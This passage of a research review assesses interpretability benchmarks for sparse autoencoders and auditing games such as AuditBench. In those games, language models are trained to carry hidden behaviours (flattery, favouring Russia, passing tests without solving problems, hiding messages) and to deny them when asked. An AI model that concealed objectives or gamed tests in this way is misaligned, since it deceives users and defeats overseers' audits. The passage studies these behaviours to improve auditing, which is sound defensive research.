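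Chanin also trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them during training. With 50 or more latents zeroed, TPP fell over time in all four. SCR fell in two of them even at its standard setting. He takes these declines as a clear fault in the scores, because they imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. But the trends start after the first 100 million tokens, so they compare partly trained SAEs with fully trained ones. Nobody knows whether later training improves the latents of an SAE trained on a real model. For example, feature absorption could get worse while reconstruction gets better. A fault in the scores is still the more likely explanation, because SCR and TPP also performed badly on the artificial data.

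Researchers mostly need these scores to choose between similar SAEs. To test them on this task, Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores showed a difference between the designs that was clearly larger than chance: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes, and one part of RAVEL. For standard SCR and TPP, a different design scored best in each of the three training runs. Chanin recommends avoiding both and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the scores he tested.

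### Good reconstruction without the true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used simpler artificial data. It had 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time and no hierarchy or correlation. The researchers gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right level of sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8.

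When every feature was equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of these three, recovered 3 of 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents for every activation, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

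Features interfere with each other heavily in this setting. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so the other 19 active features together add interference of about $\sqrt{19} \times 0.1$, or 44% of a feature's own signal. The same calculation for SynthSAEBench gives about 21%. But TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the features, so interference alone doesn't explain why the other three failed.

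In a second version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Comparing the SAEs by reconstruction would therefore have given no reason to prefer TopK.

These percentages are not general recovery rates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns against treating results from different generators, architectures and matching rules as comparable. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, but when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same benchmark, the Matryoshka SAE came last. The two studies used different training settings and measures of recovery.

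### SAEs with random parts

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three controls. One kept the latents' directions fixed at random values and trained everything else. Another fixed the encoder, $W_E$, which determines when each latent is active. The third trained the directions but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2, averaged over three training runs.

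| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The third control also nearly matched the trained SAE on automated labelling, scoring 0.88 to the SAE's 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

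Their summary makes the controls look stronger than they are, because it compares the trained SAE with whichever control did best on each score. Random directions came closest on sparse probing and near-random directions came closest on RAVEL, but no control matched the trained SAE on every score. Across two language models, two kinds of SAE and five versions of the controls, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores were equal.

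The third control is also less random than its name implies. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction and $f$ is a true feature perpendicular to it, the direction $0.8r + 0.6f$ satisfies the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space used here typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore align latents in this control substantially with the true features. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which caps the similarity with $f$ at about 0.31. The RAVEL score then fell only to 0.681 and the sparse probing score to 0.637. These results are better evidence for their conclusion.

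Fixing the directions is also a weak test of sparse probing and automated labelling, because both depend only on when latents are active. Chanin showed this by shuffling the directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent had another's direction. The sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the automated labelling score stayed at 0.790, while the RAVEL score dropped from 0.697 to 0.290.

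The random encoder is the relevant control for these two scores. It reached 0.638 on sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.5, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated labelling. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE but better than chance. Korznikov and colleagues note that an SAE with tens of thousands of latents will always have some that happen to correlate with a concept, and sparse probing selects those latents.

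### SAE latents against single neurons

One half of the MIB benchmark scores circuits, and the other tests SAEs on real models without assuming what the models' features look like. Mueller and colleagues write a short program for a task, then use the same kind of swap as IIT to look for the part of the model's activations that plays the role of one of the program's variables. For multiple-choice questions, the variable might be the position of the right answer. If the right answer is fourth in prompt A and second in prompt B, copying the features that represent this position from B into A should make the model choose A's second option. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the model and the program give the same answer.

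They compared SAE latents with single neurons, meaning the individual numbers in the activation vector. In both cases, they trained a mask to select the best ones for each variable. They also included distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the program to learn suitable directions for each variable. The table gives averages over the layers of Gemma 2.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents |
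|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, questions about colours | 77 | 63 | 51 |
| Answer position, science questions | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Which continent a city is on | 75 | 66 | 64 |
| Whether to carry a one in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 |

SAE latents had a lower average score than neurons in all 16 combinations of model and variable for which Mueller and colleagues report both, though some of the gaps were only a point or two. We can learn little about any method from the addition result, because Gemma may not use a carry variable at all. DAS found suitable directions for the other three variables, so a lack of them can't explain the SAEs' poor results.

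The mask may partly explain why SAEs did worse. It selects from far more latents than neurons, and the colour questions provided only about 100 training examples. But SAEs also did worse on the science questions, which come from a dataset of thousands.

### The assumption behind the artificial data

Both sets of artificial data assume that an activation is the sum of a few directions from a fixed list. This makes failures easier to interpret than successes. A score meant to measure SAE quality in general should work on data that fit the theory behind SAEs. SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 imperfect ones on such data, which is a failure whether or not language model activations have this structure.

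The noise and the falling scores on Gemma are evidence against SCR working on real models. The artificial data can't rule out that it does, because a concept like gender may involve many features in a real model.

Sparse probing's success carries over less easily to models whose true features are unknown. Suppose a model represents the months of the year as points on a circle, like the two neurons in Mueller's example. An SAE could cover the circle with 12 latents, one for each month, and get an excellent sparse probing score. But if the model calculates with the position on the circle, none of the 12 directions is a true feature. Matched cosine similarity couldn't show whether the latents were true features, because there would be no list of true directions to compare them with.

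Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some features may not be single directions and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include in their benchmark. They also don't know how many features or how much correlation would be realistic. Their main evidence that the benchmark resembles real models is that it reproduces patterns already seen in them. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction, both on the benchmark and on real models.

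On real models, however, the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs have good latents comes largely from SAEBench, including its SCR and TPP scores. Chanin's audit uses SynthSAEBench to decide whether SAEBench's scores can be trusted, so the argument is partly circular. A more independent check would be to train the same kinds of SAE on a real model and test whether SynthSAEBench's ranking predicts their performance on swaps like those in MIB.

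## Planting hidden behaviours in language models

Planted features test whether an SAE recovers directions that a researcher chose. But people also want such tools to uncover things they don't already know about a language model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this, called an auditing game. One group trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour. Investigators who don't know the behaviour then examine the model, and a tool does well if it helps them find the behaviour. The first group knows the right answer because it planted the behaviour, as with the shortcuts and backdoors used to test heatmaps.

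The hidden objective in that first game was to please reward models, the automatic graders that score a language model's answers during training. Three of the four teams found it. But games with human players are hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model as the investigator and gave it many more models to examine.

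### AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, with four models for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. The models rarely admit the behaviour when asked, and one model in each pair was trained more strongly not to admit it.

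The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also gets one extra tool. At the end it lists ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times per model, so each tool's overall success rate comes from 896 investigations. A list of ten common complaints about chatbots would sometimes include the right answer, so the most informative figure for a tool is how much it raises the success rate over chat alone.

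| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply from a given opening, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

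All but the last are black-box tools, which use only the model's input and output text. The helper writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the model's responses to the investigator. The helper made a large difference, since none of the three tools improved on chat alone without it.

White-box tools read or change the model's activations. The study's five included SAEs and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. On models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the average success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

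How the behaviour was trained in therefore affects which tools seem to work. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest of the four versions and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest version, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool beat chat alone by only 2.1 points. A benchmark with only the easiest version would have made several of these tools look useful.

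Much of the best tool's lead comes from the models that learned from documents. This tool, continuing raw text with a helper, found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of investigations on the two document versions. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the other two. A model trained on thousands of reports about its own behaviour may well produce another such report when asked to continue raw text. When a behaviour arises by accident, the training data usually contains no such reports, so the tool may not work as well.

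Success also depends on how well the investigator uses the tool. One planted behaviour is writing code that passes the listed test cases without solving the problem. The SAE returned features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. With honesty steering, models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. When the investigator could continue raw text without a helper, it did not try to in two thirds of its investigations.

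Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and expect it may narrow as investigators improve. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a tool's output contains nothing useful. On one of the models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, investigators found the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, and 14 with a tool called an activation oracle.

### Activation oracles

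An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt that contains a question and some placeholder tokens, one for each activation vector under study. At each placeholder, they add the vector $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

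$$h' = h + \|h\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracle learns from about a million examples, none of which come from a model with a planted behaviour. In training, it answers questions about the instructions a model was following and yes-or-no questions about a text, and it predicts the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

Much of the evidence that oracles are useful comes from auditing tests. In one, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers recorded the models' activations on prompts that didn't contain the word, then asked the oracle to name it. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier white-box methods on all four auditing tasks, and the best method of any kind on three.

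With an accuracy of 21%, the oracle was wrong about four times in five, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers when it has little information to support an answer. They also found that simple prompting did well at detecting hallucinations, a more everyday problem, so success in auditing games doesn't establish that an oracle is the best choice for other tasks. The models in these games had also been changed in only a few ways, whereas ordinary training changes a model in many.

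### Checking that the behaviour is there

The success rates assume that each model has the behaviour listed for it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* because they needed clear cases for their own method. Their method briefly trains a small share of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. They expect a model that already has the behaviour to learn it faster.

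They checked 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the Llama used for AuditBench's main results. They preregistered two criteria, meaning that they fixed them in advance:

- On prompts designed to trigger the behaviour, the model must show it in more than 50% of its responses.
- It must show the behaviour more often than the original Qwen3-14B, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference must be above 20 percentage points.

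The second criterion is needed because an ordinary model may already show the behaviour. A model that flatters users 60% of the time would meet the first criterion, but if the original does so 55% of the time, the training has added little. The first criterion excludes weak behaviours, so a model that shows its behaviour 40% of the time would fail even if the original never showed it.

Seven of the 13 models met both criteria. The intended behaviours of the six that failed were flattering users, deferring to users who are wrong, self-promotion, favouring Russian interests, writing reward functions that are easy to exploit, and hiding messages about AI welfare in generated data.

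Failing the check doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent. AuditBench describes the flattery as sensible and appropriate, but Kane and colleagues scored whether the model gave unwarranted praise to poor work, so a model could flatter users as intended and still fail. The preference for Russia is meant to be subtle, yet the check required the response's conclusion to favour Russian positions. Sheshadri and colleagues used a looser test and found that every Llama model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama. Kane and colleagues' later check also covered only one of the four training combinations, so it doesn't directly overturn AuditBench's main results, but it does mean that researchers using the Qwen models should first check that each behaviour is present.

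Missing behaviours lower the highest score a tool can get. If six of 13 models really lacked their listed behaviour, a tool that found every behaviour present would score only 54%. The gap between tools would also shrink. Two tools that found 70% and 50% of the behaviours present would score 38% and 27%, which reduces the gap from 20 percentage points to 11.

It can also reward the wrong result. A model may have learned from documents that it is supposed to flatter people, but not actually flatter them. A tool that recovers this description would be credited with finding the behaviour, while an investigator who correctly reported no unusual flattery would fail.

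A model may also have behaviours that nobody meant to plant. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models kept writing after an answer and made up the user's next message. They traced this to an error in the training data, corrected it, and retrained the models. An investigator who had reported this fault would have been right about the model but received no credit. Faults already present in the original Llama create the same problem, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them.

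### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Even a behaviour that is clearly present may be unusually easy to find, because finetuning on a single subject leaves traces throughout the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran unrelated web text through models before and after such finetuning and averaged the difference in their activations over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the finetuned model's activations, it wrote text resembling its finetuning data, even in response to unrelated requests.

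An AI investigator given the results for 33 models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them, compared with 39% for the best investigator that could only chat with the models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the training, which an outside auditor may not have.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always shifting them towards baking. When the researchers removed this shift from the activations, predictions got worse on the training texts in all three models tested, and better on unrelated text in two of them. Adding unrelated texts to the training weakened the traces, though in some models it also weakened the planted belief.

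In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training method matters when the behaviour is equally strong. ("Model organism" is the usual name for a model with a planted behaviour.) They planted three harmless behaviours in small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models trained for the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

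The models still differed widely in how easily tools could find the behaviour. Activation oracles averaged 41.1% accuracy on the directly trained models and 16.3% on models of a different design that had learned the behaviour by imitating those models' answers. They averaged 10.8% on models made with the most realistic method, which built the behaviour into the data for a stage of the model's original training. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Oracle accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two, and hardly changed in four. Adding such data therefore doesn't guarantee a harder test, even though it weakened the traces that Minder and colleagues measured.

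Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's models were trained not to admit their behaviour, and a behaviour that arises by accident may never get such training. Some of Szablewski and colleagues' imitating models were also harder to interpret than models with the behaviour built into their original training. But they tested only models with about a billion parameters, and even their most realistic method altered just one stage of training. Nobody yet knows which planted behaviours are about as hard to find as the natural ones in a large commercial model, so a success rate on one kind of planted behaviour can't be treated as an estimate for real audits.

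### Predicting what an edit will change

Another approach is to start with behaviours that nobody planted and find their causes by experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that works in four steps:

1. Collect 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a second language model pick out unexpected behaviour.
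3. Have an AI investigator edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collect new responses each time, and record how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge check how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one example, a user asked the language model Gemma to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that it gives 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, so the misleading names were a major cause of the error.

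The answer key consists of claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The explanations themselves don't serve as the key because they may be wrong or incomplete. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between reduces the effect of chance. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, and rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator had thought them worth testing.

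Editing inputs avoids the problem AXE had with the lending model, because an experimenter can change the postcode without changing the income. But edits can introduce accidental changes, so Karvonen and colleagues repeated each edit from a short description and kept the roughly 90% that gave the same result. They also removed claims with vague causes and edits that changed several things at once.

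To score a tool, they gave a language model the conversation and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. Some of these predictors could also use one tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, SAEs, and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for telling true from false among 1,294 claims about Gemma.

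| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The results were similar for a second target model, for different numbers of tool calls, and when the researchers included the claims they had filtered out.

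The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

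That may explain why the same kinds of tool do better in auditing games. A model with a secret word may have that word in its activations even when it appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it stand out. When Gemma misreads `randomNum`, the cause is in the prompt, and the difficulty is knowing that it matters. The tasks also differ, because an investigator in an auditing game has to come up with the right idea, while a CHIVE predictor only judges an idea it is given. A tool could therefore help with the first task but not the second.

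Karvonen and colleagues doubt that coming up with ideas is usually the harder part. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour, and asked older Opus models to guess the cause from only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the first three guesses included the published cause at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and the test does not cover the separate task of recognising that a behaviour is odd.

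The test also excludes tools that change prompts or activations, since a predictor could use them to run the experiment or something close to it. It therefore provides no evidence about steering or ablation. The best possible score is unknown, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. The claims concern only behaviour, so two explanations that describe different internal mechanisms but predict the same effects would score equally well.

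Anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead of predicting its result. Interpretability tools would therefore be most valuable for questions that no edit can clearly answer, such as whether a model gave a particular answer because it had recognised a test and did not mention it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that if a tool fails when its output can be checked, it deserves less trust when its output can't be. This argument is reasonable for activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders when they are used to explain a particular answer, but it doesn't settle whether they are useful for noticing that something is wrong.
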